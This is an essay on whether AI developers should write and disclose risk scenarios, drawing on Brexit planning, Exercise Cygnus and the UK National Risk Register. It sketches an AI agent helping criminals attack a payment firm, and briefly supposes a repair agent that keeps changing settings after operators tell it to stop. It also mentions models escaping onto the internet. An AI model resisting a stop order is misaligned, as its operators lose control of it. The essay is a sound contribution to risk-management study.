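# Should AI developers write down and disclose their own scenarios of misuse and loss of control?

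## What a risk scenario is and who might read it

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, try to work out in advance how those systems could do serious harm. As part of this work, they write risk scenarios. Each one describes step by step how a specific harm could come about, including its causes and consequences. The companies then have to decide who may read them. This is difficult because a scenario detailed enough to help a company's own engineers may also interest a court, a newspaper, a rival firm or a criminal. Governments, chemical companies and carmakers faced the same problem well before AI developers did.

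Most scenarios that AI developers write concern misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to cause serious harm. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, distinguish misuse from accidents by whether any human intended the harm. They add a third category, structural risks, for harms that arise from economic and political pressures.

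Loss of control is harder to define than misuse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions for Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement, even on whether people could regain control after losing it. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, refers to "no clear path to regaining control", while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. A bill in the US Senate even includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. The definition above covers the last two. This range matters for disclosure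 because one reader of a document about "loss of control" may picture a serious but temporary incident, while another pictures human extinction.

### An attack on payment services

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario includes the hazard that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm.

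A developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A criminal group buys access through ordinary-looking accounts and targets a firm that several banks in one country depend on to process payments. The agent helps the group break into the firm's systems in days, when it would otherwise have needed months or given up. The developer's monitoring software flags some of the activity on Saturday night, but nobody looks at the alert until Monday. On Sunday the payment firm notices an intruder and shuts its systems down to contain the damage. Card payments and transfers fail for two days. Shops turn customers away, some wages arrive late, and people queue for cash.

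In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to develop a risk scenario. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might enable it. Or they can start with what a model can do and project the harm it could cause. The Forum recommends combining the two.

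A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what abilities. In the story, moderately skilled criminals use a commercial AI agent to reach banks through a shared supplier, and dozens of other scenarios would fit the same threat model. Usage of the term varies. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that involves an adversary, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects to the phrase as a general label because some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. The wider sense, "who or what", is useful because it also covers harms caused by an AI system without an attacker. If there were no criminals, the payment firm's own agent, set to repair faults, might go on changing settings after the operators told it to stop. The effects on the shops and the queues would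 be the same, but this would be a loss-of-control scenario and would need a different threat model.

A contingency plan records what an organisation will do if a given scenario happens. For the payments attack, it would name the person who can suspend the criminals' accounts at three in the morning and the central bank official that person would then call. A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which decision-makers talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. The *tabletop exercise* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks questions so that participants can find out whether their plan would work. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, lists developing new plans among the uses of such discussions. AI companies hold tabletop exercises too, and accounts of some private ones became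 public in October 2026.

Scenarios, plans and exercises all come before a real emergency. Incident response, as the Frontier Model Forum uses the term, means containing an incident and recovering from it once somebody has identified it. Incident reporting comes later, and usually a company reports to an authority. A leaked scenario would show what a company fears, a leaked plan would show what it would do and how quickly, and leaked notes from an exercise might show which executive wanted to delay.

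### Reasons to write

Writing a scenario down exposes gaps. In the payments story, the alert could sit unread without anyone being careless. Perhaps no one was on the rota, and the team noticed only when it had to put a time next to each event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques and the estimated impact. It also advises them to find the steps where an attacker would struggle without AI help and concentrate safeguards there. The finished scenarios also serve as realistic test cases.

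A scenario can also help people agree on warning signs before they are under pressure. Koessler and Schuett point out that a company can treat it as a warning if events keep following the sequence in a scenario. They suggest that staff list worst cases, such as a leaked model or a model "escaping" onto the internet, think through what would follow from each, and then draft emergency response plans.

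Written scenarios also let outsiders check a developer's reasoning. A company that announces only that its risk is low gives the public no reasoning to examine. If it publishes a chain of events with the assumptions written out, critics can challenge them. A banker, for example, might object that two days without payments assumes that the banks have no fallback. Similarly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk registers, the running lists in which organisations record the risks they have identified, can be audited only if they include the scope, assumptions and methods behind each entry. This kind of checking is the only reason for writing scenarios that strictly requires readers outside the company, since a developer could find its gaps, settle its warning signs and draft much of its response in private.

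It is uncertain how well any of this works for AI. Koessler and Schuett concede that there is little evidence that scenarios from such exercises occur, and that their quality depends heavily on who takes part. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but note that AI lacks the historical data that would help quantify each step. They add that the AI scenarios already public mostly cover a single type of risk and usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm.

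### Four readers of the same text

An engineer at the developer would go straight to the middle of the payments scenario, because they cannot fix anything without knowing which activity set off the alert, what the monitoring missed, and what the agent could reach.

A bank regulator needs little of that. The regulator wants to know how many banks depend on the payment firm, how long they could manage without it, and how soon the developer would call. For a journalist, the most valuable lines may be ones that the engineer skips: the date on the document, the name of the manager who approved the agent's release, or a remark that the team thought the attack "quite likely". These details bear on whether the company took its own warning seriously.

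Attackers want nearly all the same information from a risk scenario as engineers do. A passage that explains where the safeguards fail helps engineers fix them and attackers get past them, and the bottlenecks that the Forum tells companies to identify are the points where a criminal most needs help. Cutting the technical middle of the scenario would not be enough. For example, the regulator's main concern may be that several banks share one supplier, and an attacker could use that fact to choose a target even though it contains no technical detail.

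One text therefore can't serve every legitimate reader. A developer might keep a complete version for the engineers who maintain the safeguards and give the regulator a version covering dependencies, consequences and contacts. The public version might set out the threat model, an outline of the chain of events and the company's conclusion. But readers of the public version can't tell whether a missing paragraph would have helped a criminal or only embarrassed the company. Someone independent has to compare the public version with the complete one to find out.

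### Six degrees of openness

A developer's choices, from the most closed to the most open, are these:

1. Write nothing. People may still talk about the danger, but no document exists.
2. Write for a few insiders, such as the security team, senior managers and lawyers.
3. Write for all technical staff, so that the people who know the system best can correct the account.
4. Share the text with a government or with an external reviewer, an outside body that reads it, often unredacted, and publishes its own judgement.
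5. Publish with redactions, that is, after removing passages that the developer wants to keep from a wider group.
6. Publish in full.

A company can choose several of these options at once by preparing different versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the commitments in the EU's code. Signatories agree to write scenarios for each major risk they identify, report on their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries as necessary, so the first option is not available to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes an intermediate option, a voluntary agreement under which signatories exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, which shares some of it with competitors but not the public.

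The fourth degree covers varied arrangements. Ziosi and colleagues report little consensus on how outside assessors should disclose their results, and an unresolved tension between giving assessors enough access to judge properly and protecting sensitive material. In some early audits the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and could veto the publication of negative findings, and a review on those terms adds less than its place on the list suggests.

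Disclosure is also easier to widen than to narrow. A leak can move a text from the second degree on the list to the sixth in an afternoon, and the company cannot reverse it.

### What disclosure can cost

The most familiar drawback of writing down a scenario is embarrassment if it leaks. A scenario describes things going badly, often in blunt language, and a headline may omit that the events are invented. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists "embarrassment hazard" among the ways true information can do damage.

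In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side must hand over relevant internal documents during a stage called discovery. If the payments attack happened, a shopkeeper's lawyer could use the old scenario to argue that the developer is liable because it had foreseen the attack and sold the agent anyway. Having no scenario isn't a complete defence, since the lawyer could then argue that the developer should have looked for the risk.

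The risk of helping attackers is the reason for withholding scenarios that developers can most easily defend in public. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes apply to the payments case. The details of a flaw in the firm's software would be a data hazard. The idea of attacking a shared supplier with an AI agent would be an idea hazard. Even if every criminal had already had that idea, a well-known AI company that singled it out from thousands of possibilities would create an attention hazard by shortening the attacker's search. Redaction works well against the data hazard but poorly against the attention hazard. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. The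 Frontier Model Forum addresses the risk in its own publications on AI and cyber attacks by having experts review all of them before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

Bostrom calls the loss of commercial secrets an intellectual property hazard. A rival might learn from the payments scenario what an unreleased agent can do or how the developer monitors its customers. This is a real drawback of disclosure, but it also gives developers a convenient reason to withhold a passage, since outsiders can seldom check a claim that it was commercially sensitive.

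Fear of helping attackers or rivals is mainly a reason not to publish a scenario, since a developer can still write it and restrict who reads it. Restricting readers gives much weaker protection against a lawsuit, because discovery reaches confidential files, or against a leak by one of the few people who have a copy. Fear of liability or embarrassment can therefore be a reason not to write the scenario at all.

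The prospect of disclosure could improve scenarios or stop people writing them. An author who expects a sceptical outside reader may state the assumptions and fix the weakest step in the scenario, but one who expects a hostile lawyer may discuss it by phone instead of writing it down. Bostrom suggests a similar effect among academics, who may avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear what the work would signal about them, but he doesn't measure it. Better evidence has to come from organisations whose scenarios leaked, or that had to surrender them or chose to publish them, by comparing what their staff wrote beforehand with what they were willing to write afterwards. Counting documents isn't enough, because an organisation that fears disclosure may keep producing scenarios on schedule but leave out revealing details, such as an alert that arrives on a Saturday night.

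## Britain's plans for leaving the European Union, 2015 to 2019

David Cameron, Britain's prime minister from 2010 to 2016, promised a referendum on membership of the European Union by the end of 2017 and campaigned to stay in. Officials therefore had to decide whether to write down what would happen if Britain left, an outcome their own government opposed. The Bank of England secretly studied the effects of leaving. Cameron's government mostly refused to plan for it. Later governments planned in detail, and a newspaper eventually obtained the text of their plans.

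### The Bank of England's misdirected email

In May 2015 an official at the Bank of England accidentally sent a Guardian editor an email about a confidential project. According to Channel 4 News' *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015), the private secretary to Sir Jon Cunliffe, who oversaw financial stability, had written it to senior executives. The project was called Project Bookend. A small group of economists was to examine the effects of leaving the EU, and the press and most of the Bank's staff were not to know about it.

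According to The Daily Star's *Email error reveals UK bank's EU project*, the email also said that the team should tell anyone who asked that it was looking at "a broad range of European economic issues" and not mention the referendum. The opposition Labour Party complained of "secrecy and concealment". The work was still at the planning stage and had produced no alarming findings to leak, so the embarrassment came from the secrecy and the prepared evasion.

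The Bank of England (2015) replied that nobody should be surprised to find it studying a stated government policy. It said it would not discuss the work in advance but would disclose the details "at the appropriate time", and that it would keep to this approach despite the leak. It continued planning, and by June 2016 the Bank and the Treasury, the finance ministry, had a joint contingency plan for market turmoil after a vote to leave.

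### The refusal to plan in 2016

That was the only formal plan. Voters chose to leave on 23 June 2016, by 51.89% to 48.11%. In early July, two ministers had to explain to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee why other departments had prepared nothing.

Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, first told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he doubted contingency planning had been needed before the referendum, since leaving would take years. The transcript, *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016), records that he turned to the risk of leaks only when the chair, Crispin Blunt, pressed him. Hammond said people had dismissed his warnings about leaving as scaremongering. If departments had prepared evidence of the likely consequences and it had become public, he said, voters would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign". He added that ministers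 had discussed contingency planning before the campaign and decided against it.

Two days earlier, Oliver Letwin, the minister then assembling a team to prepare for the negotiations, had given the Foreign Affairs Committee a different reason, recorded in *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). He argued that only the prime minister of the day could settle a negotiating strategy, so an earlier plan could not have bound Cameron's successor. He did not mention leaks. Blunt objected that Cameron had promised throughout the campaign to stay on whatever the result. Letwin answered that events had turned out otherwise. That is true, but it cannot explain a decision that ministers made while they still expected Cameron to stay.

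The ban was also less complete than it sounded. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, described its limits in September 2016 in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016). Cameron did not want officials talking to the Leave campaign or working out elaborate plans. But in the 28 days before the vote, when ministers were mainly out campaigning, senior officials studied what Leave campaigners were saying, discussed creating a separate trade department, and held an away-day on the problems they might face on 24 June. Heywood did not think Cameron knew about the away-day. He refused to call any of this contingency planning, because there was no agreed version of leaving to plan for.

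In a report published on 20 July, which Foster (2016) quotes at length in *Brexit*, the Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the decision not to have key departments plan for leaving "amounted to gross negligence". The committee said the decision had added to the uncertainty in Britain and among its partners, and made the new government's task "substantially more difficult". Blunt had supported leaving, but the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee reached a similar conclusion the following spring. In *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017), it found "no adequate reason" for the refusal.

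### Fear of a leak or a preferred result

Hammond's worry about leaks depends on how outsiders read a plan. Having a contingency plan for an event doesn't imply that the event is likely, but people who read about one in a newspaper may take it for a prediction based on inside knowledge, or for an intention. In the spring of 2016, a leaked plan for life outside the EU might have looked like an admission that ministers expected to lose, or like an attempt to frighten voters. It might also have reassured voters that leaving was manageable, which would have suited Cameron's side even less. A minister who can imagine those headlines has a reason not to commission the plan, even if it would never have leaked.

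Hammond's evidence suggests that ministers had this in mind, though he gave it afterwards to an unfriendly committee. It is harder to believe that it decided the matter. Blunt pointed out that civil servants prepare for a possible change of government before every general election and that this work never leaks. Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official, agreed but thought the comparison was poor because the referendum would not replace the government. The financial planning also went ahead, even though the Bank had already had one leak and news of preparations for a market panic might have unsettled investors.

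Officials had planned for withdrawal before, ahead of the 1975 referendum on membership of the European Communities, the EU's forerunner. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called this planning "fairly intensive". It covered how long negotiations would take, what leaving would cost, and what would happen to tariffs and farm subsidies.

Cameron's government openly described the consequences of leaving. It published two Treasury analyses of the economic damage and spent £9.3 million on a leaflet to every household advocating a vote to remain. Another document about the consequences would therefore not have been its first intervention in the campaign, though a workable plan for leaving would have been new.

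Political preference explains more of the evidence. When Blunt asked why the national security strategy did not mention leaving the EU, Letwin replied that the government's "firm intent" was to stay. A joint committee of both Houses of Parliament concluded that the lack of planning "indicated the prioritisation of political interests above national security", as Foster reported in *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* (2016). Heywood recalled that the civil service, under a tight instruction, had done "zero work" on a vote for independence before Scotland's 2014 referendum. He said politicians were "very reluctant to put their names to two different scenarios". The government was willing to prepare for a danger that neither side was campaigning for, and rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016.

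Still, the two motives are hard to separate, since a leak was dangerous to ministers mainly because they had committed themselves to one result. An AI developer about to release a model also has a preferred result. Restricting who can read a scenario about that model would lower the risk of a leak, but it wouldn't make managers more willing to have the scenario written.

Heywood's evidence points to one way around this. Officials could do more before the EU referendum than before the Scottish one partly because Parliament had asked for papers on the alternatives to membership, which gave them a start on planning for exit. The committee wanted to go further, and recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes in any future referendum. That would make planning routine, so the existence of a plan would reveal nothing about what ministers expected.

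### Operation Yellowhammer

The next danger was that Britain would leave without an agreement with the EU. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2017), the Foreign Affairs Committee warned in March 2017 that failing to plan for "no deal" would repeat the mistake of 2016. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinates emergency planning, began planning for this in June 2018 under the name Operation Yellowhammer.

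British officials wrote planning assumptions for leaving the European Union. The UK Government's *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) describes these as a common, "stretching" scenario for everyone to plan against. An organisation that could cope with this scenario should also be reasonably ready for most milder ones.

In the central chain of events, officials assumed that 50 to 85% of lorries on the shortest Channel crossings might not have their paperwork ready for French customs. French ports had little room to hold them, so the unready lorries would block others and could cut traffic to between 40 and 60% of normal within a day. Lorries might wait up to two and a half days to cross. Three-quarters of Britain's medicines came by this route, and some had too short a shelf life to stockpile.

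In August 2019 someone leaked the assumptions to the Sunday Times. The coverage focused on possible shortages of food, fuel and medicine, as Civil Service World's *Gove told to explain how no-deal Brexit planning will mitigate 'worst-case scenario'* (2019) shows. Michael Gove, the minister responsible for the preparations, replied on Twitter that this was "a worst case scenario" and that the government had taken significant steps in the previous three weeks.

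The government also said, misleadingly, that the paper was out of date. The version it later published is dated 2 August 2019, nine days after Boris Johnson became prime minister. In letters printed in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019), Gove said that the assumptions came from the previous government, but he also called the document "the most recent complete iteration".

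### Base case or reasonable worst case

According to The New European, the copy of the Operation Yellowhammer document that reached the Sunday Times was headed "base scenario", while the one the government published was headed "reasonable worst case". The New World's *Government releases six-page summary of Operation Yellowhammer documentation* noted that the text beneath the two headings was almost identical. The change in wording matters because a base case is what planners expect, whereas a reasonable worst case is the most severe version they still find plausible.

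In its factsheet, the UK Government insisted that Yellowhammer had never been a base case. It conceded that some versions had used the phrase "base scenario", but only for starting conditions such as the date of departure. Gove drew the same distinction in his *2019 Statement on Operation Yellowhammer*, telling MPs that the base scenario consisted of "unarguable facts", such as new customs checks, and that officials had built the worst case on them. The Scottish Government said that its copy had also been a "base scenario". The UK Government replied that an accompanying note had defined the worst case as "the worst plausible, not most likely" form of a risk.

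The government was probably right that the paper described a reasonable worst case. The National Audit Office had reported in March 2019, months before the leak, that departments were planning for one. But anyone who received a paper headed "base scenario" had good reason to take it for the expected outcome. Keir Starmer, then Labour's spokesman on leaving the EU, called it a "likely scenario" in Parliament, and Gove rebuked him for it.

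A different heading would not have fixed the problem, because the text under it mixes several kinds of claim. It was a legal fact that Britain would lose its rights as a member, but a forecast that businesses would remain poorly prepared, and officials had marked that forecast for review. The document explicitly presents the longest lorry delays as part of the worst case, but it also states without qualification that protests "will take place across the UK" and that demand for energy "will be met". Officials rated a failure in the supply of water-treatment chemicals as unlikely, but they gave no probability for most of the other events. A reader would have struggled to tell which lines were deliberately pessimistic.

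AI companies have said that they do not treat their own scenarios as inevitable. That disclaimer helps, but the Yellowhammer case suggests that authors also need to label each claim as known, expected or assumed for planning.

### The Commons vote and the missing paragraph

The House of Commons can require the government to produce documents by passing a motion called a humble Address, a procedure that the Procedure Committee (2019) reviewed in the spring of that year. On 9 September 2019 Dominic Grieve, a former attorney general, used such a motion to demand the Yellowhammer papers, as well as messages between named advisers and officials about Johnson's decision to suspend Parliament. The House passed it by 311 votes to 302.

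Hansard (2019) records both sides of the argument in Parliament. Grieve said that nothing in the Yellowhammer documents revealed so far seemed to touch on national security, and that they concerned "the day-to-day life of this country". Gove replied that civil servants needed a "safe space" for advice. He cited the Cabinet Secretary's warning that the humble Address had a "chilling effect", harming both the operation of government and the public record of its decisions. In other words, officials who expect Parliament to publish their advice will write less of it down. Gove gave no example of a document that officials had avoided writing for this reason, and he objected mainly to the demand for private messages. He had already promised to publish a revised version of the planning assumptions.

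Two days after the vote he released the assumptions but refused to hand over the messages. He withheld the fifteenth paragraph of the assumptions as commercially sensitive, though he offered to let Privy Counsellors, who are mostly senior politicians, read the full text in person.

The redaction had little chance of working, because Rosamund Urwin, the Sunday Times journalist who had reported the leak, had seen a complete copy. The forum page *Government Publishes Operation Yellowhammer Plans* reproduces the posts in which she began quoting the missing paragraph. Its first point was that EU tariffs would make British petrol exports uncompetitive, and it then covered the industry's plans. This could well have been commercially sensitive, but publishing it could also have led to more bad press about fuel. Outsiders could assess the government's stated reason for the redaction only because the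 paragraph had already leaked.

### Effects on preparation

It is hard to show that publication improved Britain's preparations, though it did lead to sharper questions. After the leak, Hilary Benn, who chaired the Commons committee on leaving the EU, asked Gove what the government had done about each risk and how far that had reduced it. Gove promised to publish the measures alongside the revised assumptions, and a later government report on readiness explained how officials had compiled Yellowhammer, according to Civil Service World's *Government Brexit bible sheds light on Yellowhammer development*. The government was also spending an extra £2.1 billion on preparing for no deal, as the BBC's *Brexit* reported. But Gove had claimed on the day of the leak that preparations were already speeding up, so little of any improvement can be credited to the disclosure.

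A better argument for openness is that the people best placed to shorten the queues worked outside the government. In the document's scenario, the queues came mainly from traders without the right paperwork, and officials expected businesses to stay unready partly because they had no "concrete situation" to prepare for. Gove counted about 750 government communications on no deal, including more than 100 technical notices. These told firms what to do, but an official account of how bad the delays might get could have persuaded more of them to act. In March 2019 a Commons committee, in a notice carried by Wired-Gov's *Brexit*, had already partly blamed problems in obtaining extra capacity for priority goods on an "unusual and secretive approach to procurement".

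Publication didn't stop officials writing worst cases either, though people still mistook them for predictions. In a later committee session, which the Labour MP Stephen Kinnock reproduced on his website, Gove was defending a scenario with a queue of 7,000 lorries. Kinnock asked how long the problem would last. Gove said it was understandable to read the scenario that way, but repeated that "it is not a prediction". The planning probably continued partly because a permanent team was by then doing it routinely, and no minister had to decide afresh whether to have a worst case.

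Officials may have written the later versions more guardedly, but only a comparison of internal drafts could show this. The assumptions were never tested in practice, because Britain left with an agreement in January 2020.

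## Britain's emergency exercises and risk registers, from pandemics to AI

The officials who wrote the Operation Yellowhammer assumptions also coordinated Britain's preparations for floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Ministers had pandemic scenarios written and rehearsed, but they did not publish the results of the largest rehearsal until four years later, after a real pandemic had begun.

### Exercise Cygnus

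Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, organised it for the Department of Health. More than 950 people took part, from twelve other government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and several prisons.

In the scenario, Britain was seven weeks into an outbreak of a new influenza strain. Up to half the population could fall ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived. Ministers and officials held mock meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, while local planners worked out how they would cope with absent staff and full hospitals.

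The report on the exercise, finished in 2017, concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Organisations had their own plans, but nobody had an overview of how the plans fitted together. Hospitals expected to free beds by discharging patients into social care, which did not have room for them. Local planners doubted they could handle the number of deaths. The report set out four main lessons and 22 more detailed ones.

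The Department of Health refused freedom of information requests for the report, arguing that officials needed to develop policy from it in private. In March 2020, a few days into the first lockdown, the Sunday Telegraph described its conclusions. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May. The government released the report that October, while Moosa Qureshi, a health service doctor, was campaigning for it through legal action.

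The refusal is hard to justify as a way of keeping information from attackers. A natural pandemic has no attacker who could exploit a shortage of care home beds. Someone planning a biological attack might find that information useful, but most of the lessons were about coordination. The argument for privacy is better, and resembles the "safe space" that Gove later claimed for advice on leaving the EU. It is reasonable for the first few months after an exercise, when officials are still deciding what to do, but it had become weak by 2020.

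The United States had a similar experience. Between January and August 2019, its health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with other federal agencies, a dozen states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new influenza virus. The planners projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 deaths. Agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, and states struggled to find out what equipment they could get. The draft report was marked "not to be disclosed", but The New York Times made it public on 19 March 2020, when hospitals were already short of masks.

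### Secrecy and unused lessons

Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, criticised the handling of exercises in its first report, in July 2024. Its evidence suggests that a failure to act on lessons officials already had, more than secrecy, left Britain unprepared.

By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. One reason was Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit. The National Audit Office found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to no-deal preparations, and health officials paused some of their pandemic work to help prepare. The people who needed to act already had the Cygnus report, so they would have learned nothing new from its publication. After the exercise, officials did draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis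 of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

To reduce secrecy, the inquiry recommended that British governments publish a report within three months of every emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, unless national security prevents it. If that rule had applied to Exercise Cygnus, an MP or a care-home owner could have asked every year how many of the 22 lessons were complete. Those questions might have kept staff working on the lessons when no-deal Brexit planning needed people, though nobody can show that they would have.

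Publication could also have exposed a weakness in the choice of scenario. The inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. Cygnus was also based on influenza, so readers of its report might not have noticed the problem. But in February 2016 officials had also held Exercise Alice, a smaller rehearsal of an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and had discussed quarantine and contact tracing. The report on Alice became public only in 2021. An outside epidemiologist who had seen both reports could have asked why the national plan drew so heavily on the influenza exercise.

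### The classified assessment and the public register

Britain had told the public about the danger of a pandemic for years through its National Risk Register, which it has published since 2008. A pandemic has long been among the most serious risks, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Before 2023, the planning scenario described an influenza-like illness. Publishing a scenario therefore did not guarantee that anyone would prepare for it, or that it was the right one.

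The public register is the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Government departments use the classified document, as do local groups of emergency services and councils. The public one is for businesses, charities, academics and others who plan for emergencies. The government directs households to simpler advice elsewhere.

The department responsible for each risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it, the same kind used in Yellowhammer. An internal method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence requires the scenario to be detailed enough for contingency planning. Officials consult experts and discard highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. For attacks, they weigh the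 attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They also score the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Outside experts challenge the results.

Each risk gets a score from one to five for likelihood and another for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives a future pandemic the top impact score and a 5 to 25% chance, assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms. The scales let a planner compare a flood with a cyber attack, but they are crude at the extremes. The highest band for deaths in the 2025 edition starts just above 1,000, so a loss-of-control incident that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone.

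### What the public version leaves out

The public register became much more informative in 2023. According to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), that edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. Officials adopted a "transparent by default" approach and withheld highly sensitive information in only a few cases, for national security or commercial reasons. They also removed chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually do damage, such as climate change, and limited the register to acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response.

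Some of the withholding is visible in the 2025 edition, where the UK Government grouped the most sensitive risks on its chart and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. This hides which target officials consider most exposed, but it also hides the worst risk in each group. The likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from four to three in that edition, and readers cannot tell which kind of attack had become less likely. The government also dropped the chart for malicious drone incidents and listed the removal in the table of changes without explaining it.

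Updates also started to become more frequent with the 2025 edition. Officials now reassess risks as evidence changes instead of waiting for a complete review, and the public register is supposed to be updated accordingly. In response to Covid-19, they began using several different scenarios for some risks, which addresses the weakness the inquiry identified.

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online reported seven additions, including election interference and cyber attacks on water, police and data infrastructure, and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. After further analysis, officials raised the impact rating for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic. They also added "digital resilience failure", based on the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled computers around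 the world in July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives this kind of outage a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Such a wide range is of limited help to a hospital manager choosing what to prepare for, but a single estimate would understate the uncertainty.

The government still leaves some highly sensitive areas of conflict out of the register, and it has crisis plans with no public version. It is revising its "War Books", classified plans for direct threats to Britain that it last updated in 2004, as Defence Online also reported. Ministers announced the revision, so they evidently saw little harm in people knowing that the plans exist, as long as nobody outside government could read them.

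### Where loss of control appears

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios of losing control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, but he did not say whether the next one would include those scenarios. He added that the science department had its own AI risk register, which covered risks ranging from national security to the economy and included loss-of-control scenarios.

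The departmental register does not appear to be public, and Jarvis gave no title, date or link for it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate described the department's Central AI Risk Function, which coordinates work on reducing AI risks, but did not mention a register. Parliament therefore knows that officials have written loss-of-control scenarios, but not what happens in them, how likely officials think they are, or who is supposed to respond.

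The published material on AI is no substitute. In January 2025 the government's study of chronic risks was still classified, and the public register gave only a list of headings. Six months later ministers published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, with a four-page chapter on AI. The chapter covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyber attacks, an arms race and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It does not cover loss of control, although it warns in general terms that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The analysis does show that officials can turn a classified assessment into a public one fairly quickly. It also shows how they can mark a gap. End-to-end encryption is on the list of 26 risks but has no chapter, only a note that the analysis is under review.

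The July 2026 update did not add loss of control to the public register as a separate risk. None of the additions described in the official guide is a loss-of-control scenario, and the UK Government still classes "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk. The guide describes AI mainly as making other risks worse, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI affect the emergencies they are responsible for. A department may therefore consider an AI system that disrupts a power grid, but it would class the scenario as a power cut.

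The chronic label suits some of the harms from AI, such as the gradual loss of jobs, but not a sudden loss of control. In October, the Cabinet Office itself warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The label matters because an acute risk receives a worst-case scenario, a likelihood score and a list of what responders would need, while a chronic risk receives a broader discussion of possible futures.

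There are reasonable objections to giving loss of control an ordinary entry. The internal method paper lists insufficient evidence among the obstacles to assessing a risk, and experts disagree about whether and when AI systems could seriously undermine human control. It is also unclear whether officials should treat such an event as an accident, whose likelihood is estimated over five years, or as an attack, estimated over two. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI research body, found in tests that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, it would double twelve times in five years, and any percentage officials put on the scenario would be close to a guess. But the register already prints wide ranges for uncertain risks, so this uncertainty is a better argument for publishing a wide range than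 for publishing no scenario.

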